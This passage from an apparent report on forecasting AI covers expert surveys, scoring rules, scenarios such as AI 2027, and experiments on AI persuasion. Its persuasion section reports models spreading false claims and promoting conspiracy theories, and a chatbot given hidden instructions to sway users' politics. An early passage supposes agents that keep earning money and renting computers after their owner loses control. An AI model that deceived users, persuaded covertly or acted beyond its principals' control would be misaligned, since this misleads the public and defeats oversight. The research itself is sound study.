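Even with much better agents, a firm may not profit from removing the last person. Suppose that a firm's agents make 1,000 important decisions a year and get one of them badly wrong, at a cost of $1 million. A supervisor who costs $150,000 a year and catches half of these mistakes saves the firm an average of $500,000 a year, so a rival with no supervisor would be $350,000 a year worse off on average.

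This is a good argument against expecting many firms with nobody in them, but a much weaker one against expecting firms with one person where there used to be 500. Those firms would affect employment and power almost as much. An employee who finds out that a company is helping to build a weapon can refuse to work on it or call a journalist. A company with one owner and no staff lacks this protection, as does an army without soldiers. Its agents might also keep earning money and renting computers after the owner lost control of them.

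Agents are running a firm if it still wins new customers and recovers from a failure nobody had planned for while everyone, including the owner and all contractors, stays away for three months. This is a stricter test than high revenue with few employees, because a firm like that may rely on contractors. There was no well-documented case of a firm passing the stricter test by December 2026.

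## Asking experts and writing scenarios

A trend line can suggest when agents will be able to run a firm, but not how soon banks, courts and investors will let them. For questions like this, forecasters ask well-informed people for probabilities or write scenarios describing how events could unfold. They have used both methods on AI long enough for us to compare some of their predictions with what happened.

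### Turning opinions into a probability

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and other forecasters. In late 2025 it asked the panel when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The question is a loose stand-in for when agents will run firms, but it is usable because people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether this had happened.

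The best-known procedure for combining experts' answers is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would affect warfare. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle or for a set number of rounds.

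Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate the group, and a junior virologist who knows that a certain laboratory step usually fails can change everyone's estimate. But the experts may move their estimates towards the middle just to fit in. If they all share a false belief, further rounds will only make them more confident of it.

The facilitator then has to combine the final answers. Suppose five specialists estimate the chance of some event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 16%. Most studies report the median, because one extreme answer can't move it far. For a catastrophic risk, however, it would be careless to dismiss the 60% estimate without reading the reasons for it.

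A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

This rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

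### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity over four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

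By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
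| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

The Brier score also makes the two groups look more alike than they were. The experts had given the gold medal almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters had, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for it. The negative logarithm of the probability, which developers also use to measure a language model's loss, separates the groups more clearly. The superforecasters scored 3.8 and the experts 2.5.

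One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because an event with a 2.3% probability should still happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent mistakes would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four questions wrong.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less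 accurate for climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. The median still showed no sign of beating the rule that extended the trend.

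The correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose views about the rest of the century deserved more trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term questions are hard to find.

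A later project tried to find better stand-ins by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a sensible way to choose what to watch, even if nobody changes their mind before 2030.

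### A threshold that models had already crossed

Experts can also be wrong about the present. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics caused by people, accidentally or deliberately. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models were assumed to gain several new capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

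In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it.

Virologists don't necessarily follow what the newest models can do, so the organisers of such a survey should run the available tests first and show everyone the results. The study remained useful despite the wrong date because the researchers had asked for the risk both with and without the new capabilities. A government could correct the date and still use the estimate with the capabilities, which was 1.5%. It couldn't adopt that figure unchanged, however, because the estimate assumed several capabilities and the test covered only one.

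It would take a very long time to find out whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer to the truth. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so such a decade would be only slight evidence for the lower rate, even though the higher one means five times as many expected deaths.

An experiment can give quicker feedback on one step of the threat model. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests the models had helped less than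 the forecasters expected.

Experts may therefore have underestimated how well a model would do on a written test but overestimated how much it would help someone at a laboratory bench. A panel can easily make both mistakes if it doesn't separate capability from use. The forecasters also said that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the risk of an outbreak would double. If they are right, better laboratory help is important, but other obstacles would remain.

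The participants' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The Delphi method aims for this convergence, but nobody knows yet whether the estimates became more accurate.

### A panel that answers every month

Frequent surveys should reduce the problem of outdated knowledge, but LEAP's forecasts have also fallen behind quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that the best agent completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

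| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which an 8-hour horizon has a 50% chance | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the panel's forecast for the whole year, with more than seven months left.

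By November, the best model's 50% horizon was about 40 hours. Even if its 80% horizon was only a tenth of that, or 4 hours, it would exceed all three medians.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had found for the period since 2019. Reaching 8 hours would take only one and a quarter more doublings, yet the median expert expected this to take at least three more years. The median expert may have been a different person on each question, so perhaps nobody held both views. Still, an organiser could have pointed out the mismatch and asked what would slow progress so sharply in 2027.

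An earlier LEAP forecast was off by several years, but the size of that error depended on just a few programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If it had solved three fewer, it would have scored about 13%, close to the forecast for 2026.

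Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In another survey, more than 400 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems, they expected a top score of 88%, and the best model scored 81%. Raising every forecast to correct for the tournament's errors would have made the SWE-bench forecast less accurate.

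These forecasters volunteered, and many probably followed AI closely. Their median year for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for a weaker standard, a system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost (assuming this happens before 2100). The definitions can't explain the twenty-year gap, since the group with the stricter definition gave the earlier date. Who was asked probably explains much of it, so a report on a survey should describe the panel as carefully as the answers.

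The volunteers with short timelines did no better on the 2025 questions than those with long ones. As in the 2022 tournament, one to three years of results didn't show whose view of the more distant future was right.

### What a story adds

Surveys normally treat each question separately, but one event can change the chances of many others. Scenario planning, which Herman Kahn developed at RAND in the 1950s and Shell took up in the 1970s, is meant to show how events affect one another. Planners usually start by listing factors that could vary and end with two or three contrasting accounts of the future. CFG, a European think tank, started with 25 factors for its scenarios about AI.

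An analyst studying the danger of biological attacks might write four scenarios by varying whether the best models have public weights and whether companies must screen orders for genetic material. In the scenario with public weights and no screening, a safeguard inside a company's chatbot hardly matters. Analysts could easily miss this in a survey with separate questions about each measure.

A second approach is to write one long story, year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in August 2021 in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and went on to 2023. Working forwards removes the temptation to choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, as most story writers do.

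Kokotajlo describes the benefits of writing scenarios in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Writing out every step can show that a future that sounded absurd is quite plausible, or reveal a gap nobody can fill in one that sounded plausible. It can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo asked what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings, and how companies would try to control it, only when he reached the point in his scenario where millions of people talked to them.

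The disadvantage of a scenario is that every added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 95% a step, the probability is only about 60%.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it feel more likely, even though it can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because relations break off in every case where both events happen. The invasion supplied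 a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have judged how coherent the story was.

Readers should give a scenario as a whole a very low probability and look for the steps on which its outcome depends, since those steps may still be likely. For example, dismissing a warning about AI-run armies because the author also guessed the wrong country can be a serious mistake.

### Letting people play the decisions

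In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles such as a minister, the head of an AI company and an attacker. An organiser describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the organiser describes the consequences. This can reveal choices that a single author wouldn't think of, because each player wants something different.

Suppose an exercise starts with a company discovering that its next model can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. The player representing the company wants to release the model before a competitor releases a similar one. The player acting as minister tries to order stricter screening of genetic material but finds that the ministry has no legal power to do so. That gap in the law exists today and can be fixed, however unlikely the rest of the story is.

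The results of scenario games are poor evidence about probabilities. If the player acting as a minister delays a release in seven games out of ten, it doesn't follow that a real minister would do so 70% of the time. The players aren't risking their careers, and the organiser's beliefs determine what happens after each decision. The evidence that scenarios help organisations is also mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from Shell.

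### What the 2018 report got right

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) looked at attacks that AI might make possible within five years. It was published in February 2018, four months before OpenAI published its first GPT model, and drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors reasoned from general properties of AI systems, which can do some tasks more cheaply than people, are easy to copy, and let an attacker stay at a distance from the victim.

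They concluded from this that attackers would no longer have to choose between many crude attacks and a few carefully tailored ones. Carlini and colleagues turned the same reasoning into prices seven years later. Brundage and colleagues also expected imitation voices, automated hacking, cheaper surveillance and more targeted propaganda. In one of their stories, criminals study the online profile of a woman who manages robots and send her an infected brochure about model trains.

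The report's forecasts were right about the direction of several important uses. Someone imitated President Biden's voice in calls to voters in January 2024, and Anthropic reported an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in November 2025. Both came after the five years the report covered, although smaller cases may have happened earlier without attracting attention. Its forecasts of physical attacks have held up less well. In its most elaborate story, a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and carries a bomb towards her, and nothing quite like that is known to have happened.

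Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that are hard to trace. In the two cases above, investigators identified the consultant behind the Biden call, and Anthropic could see how the spies were using its model. Companies that rent out models can keep records that help investigators. But this comparison is biased because it can't include attacks that no one has traced or noticed.

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied about 200 reported cases of generative AI misuse between January 2023 and March 2024. Collections of such reports are the best available check on which predicted uses people have tried, but they are biased towards cases that somebody noticed.

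The 2018 report gives no probabilities and states that its stories are not definitive forecasts, so it can't be given a Brier score. This was reasonable for a first survey of the dangers, but a reader in 2018 couldn't have learned from it whether to prepare first for imitation voices or for exploding robots.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

"What 2026 looks like" is easier to check because almost every paragraph describes a particular year. Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and to find in 2025 that running models for longer mattered more than making them bigger. He expected AI assistants to finally do useful economic work by 2026. The groups of cooperating models he called "bureaucracies" are similar to the teams of agents developers now build.

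*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or unclear, and seven were wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully correct, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on the evaluation and relied mostly on intuition, so small differences mean little. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society.

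His largest mistakes fit that pattern. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories for different political groups. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he remains unsure how large the hidden effects are. He expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also thought that language models would become agents by learning to play games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

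That last mistake shows that a forecast can be right about an outcome but wrong about the steps leading to it. Useful agents arrived roughly when the story predicted, so it would have helped someone plan for their effects. But anyone watching for progress in Diplomacy as the first sign would have been misled, because an AI already played the game well in 2022, three years before the date in the story.

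Kokotajlo admits he had some luck with the years. There is also selection bias, since people still discuss this essay mainly because so much of it came true, and nobody checks the forgotten predictions that others made about AI in 2021. The essay shows that someone could foresee a good deal by asking what the obvious next step was, but not how often this method works.

*Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong and the rest undecided. The essay wrongly predicted that open models would fade, which is a serious mistake for anyone planning against catastrophic misuse.

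### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a more alarming scenario. AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and superintelligence follows within a year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. It draws on trends, expert comments and exercises like those described above.

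The title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. As an invented example, if an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of the next three years and 35% after that, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with events. They estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as that of impressive but unreliable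 assistants, had come true on time.

The overall grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, such as benchmarks or revenue, and got 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. They reported the less flattering figure, but they were grading their own work.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates several times. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the complete automation of programming at an AI company from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

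The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that "AI 2027" had predicted for five months later. These forecasters are well known for expecting fast progress, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

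All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group used several extrapolations and a more complex model, which gave median dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These dates deserve attention, but the evidence for them is narrower than the number of methods suggests, because many of the calculations rely on METR's estimate or on figures about one company, Anthropic. Those calculations could all be wrong together. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues thought the matter was urgent,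 so they published quickly, before working out why their earlier model had failed.

For someone planning safeguards, the revisions are more useful than any single date. Within nine months, the same group went from judging its scenario too fast to finding that actual progress was ahead of it on the measure that matters most for what happens next. It now looks reckless to rely on these systems arriving after 2029, but a plan that works only if they arrive in 2027 would waste a lot of effort if progress slowed.

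### Which method to use

For a quantity with a long record, such as a benchmark score or the price of reading a page, the forecaster should start with the trend. Experts can then say why the trend might break, and they should have to give a reason before forecasting something far from it. Given LEAP's track record, the forecaster should also check the experts' answers against measurements every few months.

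A panel is more useful for forecasting a single event with no trend to extrapolate, such as the first rule that lets an agent order someone's detention. Lawyers and officials would know which obstacles remain, while superforecasters may be better at judging how often governments overcome them. The organiser should give both groups the latest facts, collect their answers separately before any discussion, and report the range along with the median.

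Neither group can give a reliable figure for a rare catastrophe. It helps to divide the threat model into steps and ask the people who know each one, for instance virologists about laboratory work and police about detection. Each should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. With four steps, if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of up to 81 in either direction. The product is too uncertain to be a precise forecast, but the separate estimates can show which step most needs an experiment like Active Site's.

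Scenarios work best when the outcome depends on how several uses interact, and exercises work best when it depends on what people with power would decide. Either can supply questions for the other methods. For example, a scenario might describe a firm whose agents keep trading after its only owner dies. Its author could then ask company lawyers in several countries who would have the authority to close the firm's bank account. The lawyers could answer without forecasting anything.

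## Testing predictions about persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. His post, reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), included no deadline and no way to measure the outcome, so nobody can give the prediction a Brier score. But researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on both his claim about the capability and his vaguer claim about its effects.

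Persuasion is also unusually easy to test. An experimenter can ask people for their opinion, have a model argue with them, and then ask again. Realistic tests of most other dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, are expensive or unethical.

### Matching people, then beating experts

For about two years after Altman's post, models seemed to be roughly as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread around the average.)

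The results behind that average differed widely between studies, and the average was out of date when the analysis appeared in December 2025, because Hölbling and colleagues had stopped collecting studies in May and several of the studies used GPT-3. In four of the seven, people read a single message and couldn't reply, although conversation is much more persuasive. In Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues' *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), 835 people read texts on ten political questions, and the texts by GPT-4 changed their views no more than a neutral text did.

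Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations on a much larger scale. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 issues, and everyone rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

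Larger models were more persuasive, which some had feared would favour whoever owned the largest, but the gain was only about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different post-training differed by 3.5 points. Using information about the person, a common worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point.

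Post-training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. The most successful training method used a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from 6, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Anyone who can adapt a small public model can therefore build persuasive AI, and a rule that covered only the largest models would not apply to it.

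These experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added skilled ones in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations. Some were the top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people on the 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

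| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 competitive debaters | about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
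| AI models | an instruction to provide information | about 13 points |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, making the AI more than three times as effective (nearly three times in the paper's first version). The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people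 may treat a few pence from a study bonus very differently from a real donation. The canvassers were also probably not at their best when typing to strangers.

### Why speed matters

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. At the debaters' pace of 34 words a minute, a 294-word message would have taken them almost nine minutes, and a whole conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

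To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down to the debaters' speed and limited it to messages of about the same length. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The people it talked to rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

The likely explanation is that an AI can put far more information into a short conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The 2025 experiments had already suggested that information matters, because the best of eight prompts told models to provide facts and evidence. Prompts based on moral appeals or on the methods of experienced canvassers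 did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. In those experiments, each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to fewer than five. They still tied with the slowed AI, which made more than twice as many. Each of their claims may have been more persuasive, or the debaters may have been persuasive in ways that the count doesn't measure.

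If speed is the AI's main advantage, that advantage may shrink in spoken conversation. Most people speak several times faster than the debaters wrote, and an AI on the phone can't usefully speak faster than its listener can follow. Forecasts about AI phone calls to voters should therefore rest on separate evidence. The tie is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a campaign could run thousands of copies of even the slowed AI at once but couldn't hire thousands of top debaters.

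### Arguing for falsehoods

A persuader who needs many claims will be tempted to invent some. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell when they were being given false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the other side had lied.

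In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true beliefs are easier to argue for than false ones. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A model then argued either for or against the theory. About 91% of the theories were false.

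| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the model was free to lie, then, telling the truth gave it no reliable advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations even with them in place. People also rated the model as more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a theory, perhaps because it was encouraging an idea they already half believed.

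Other results were more reassuring. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its original level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

These protections depend on whoever runs the model. A propagandist can leave out the instruction to be accurate or use a public model without safeguards, and won't send corrections afterwards. But the results suggest that the companies behind the most popular chatbots could prevent a lot of this harm on their own products with fairly little effort.

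### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

These experiments all guaranteed that the conversation took place. To see what happens without that guarantee, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app. They recruited American voters, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

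One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

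Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a monthly payment of $1,500 as an imaginary ballot proposal. The open conversation changed support for it by 21 percentage points, and the hidden campaign changed support by 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to carry out the hidden campaign. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the policy mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other subjects came up less often than economics, with abortion in 0.04% of conversations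 and immigration in 0.3%.

But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive an argument was 0.068 standard deviations. If everyone had received one, the overall effect would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A brief remark during a chat about household budgets seems to persuade much less than a conversation about the policy. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about the policy in a hidden attempt and 212 in an open one.

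Timing also makes the gap look larger than it is. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the other group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of an argument was 0.14. That figure is less reliable because these people weren't randomly selected, but it suggests that some of the effect had faded.

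Even though the chatbot was restrained, its users were slightly more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more influence per conversation but would also be easier to catch. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and people noticed quickly.

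The experiment can't rule out stronger effects from a more determined company. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and the 2025 experiments suggest that training a model for persuasion would have made it more effective. Their participants also knew they were in a study. On the other hand, few participants are likely to have had firm views on a basic income, and Velez and colleagues paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. Both probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election.

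### Getting anyone to listen

The political communication researcher Felix Simon had expected something like this. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. AI has made the argument almost free, but the total cost has fallen by only a quarter to a half because most of the money now goes on finding people who will listen. The makers of election deepfakes in 2024 also struggled to get people's attention.

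Tadepalli looked for real-world effects and found hardly any. Republicans, who paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, did worse than the polls had predicted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

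The evidence about influence operations is stronger than the election result, although it leaves out any operations that OpenAI failed to catch, and the models in that first report are now old. The election result is weak evidence about conversational AI because most of the money was spent on advertisements, which can't respond to people. A party can also lose for other reasons even if its advertising helps slightly.

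Texting matches the experiments more closely. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", says his campaign uses chatbots to text voters so that people feel heard. Few voters reply, though. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a company that sells such a service said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Even by the company's figures, only 0.5% to 2% of the voters a campaign texts exchange that many.

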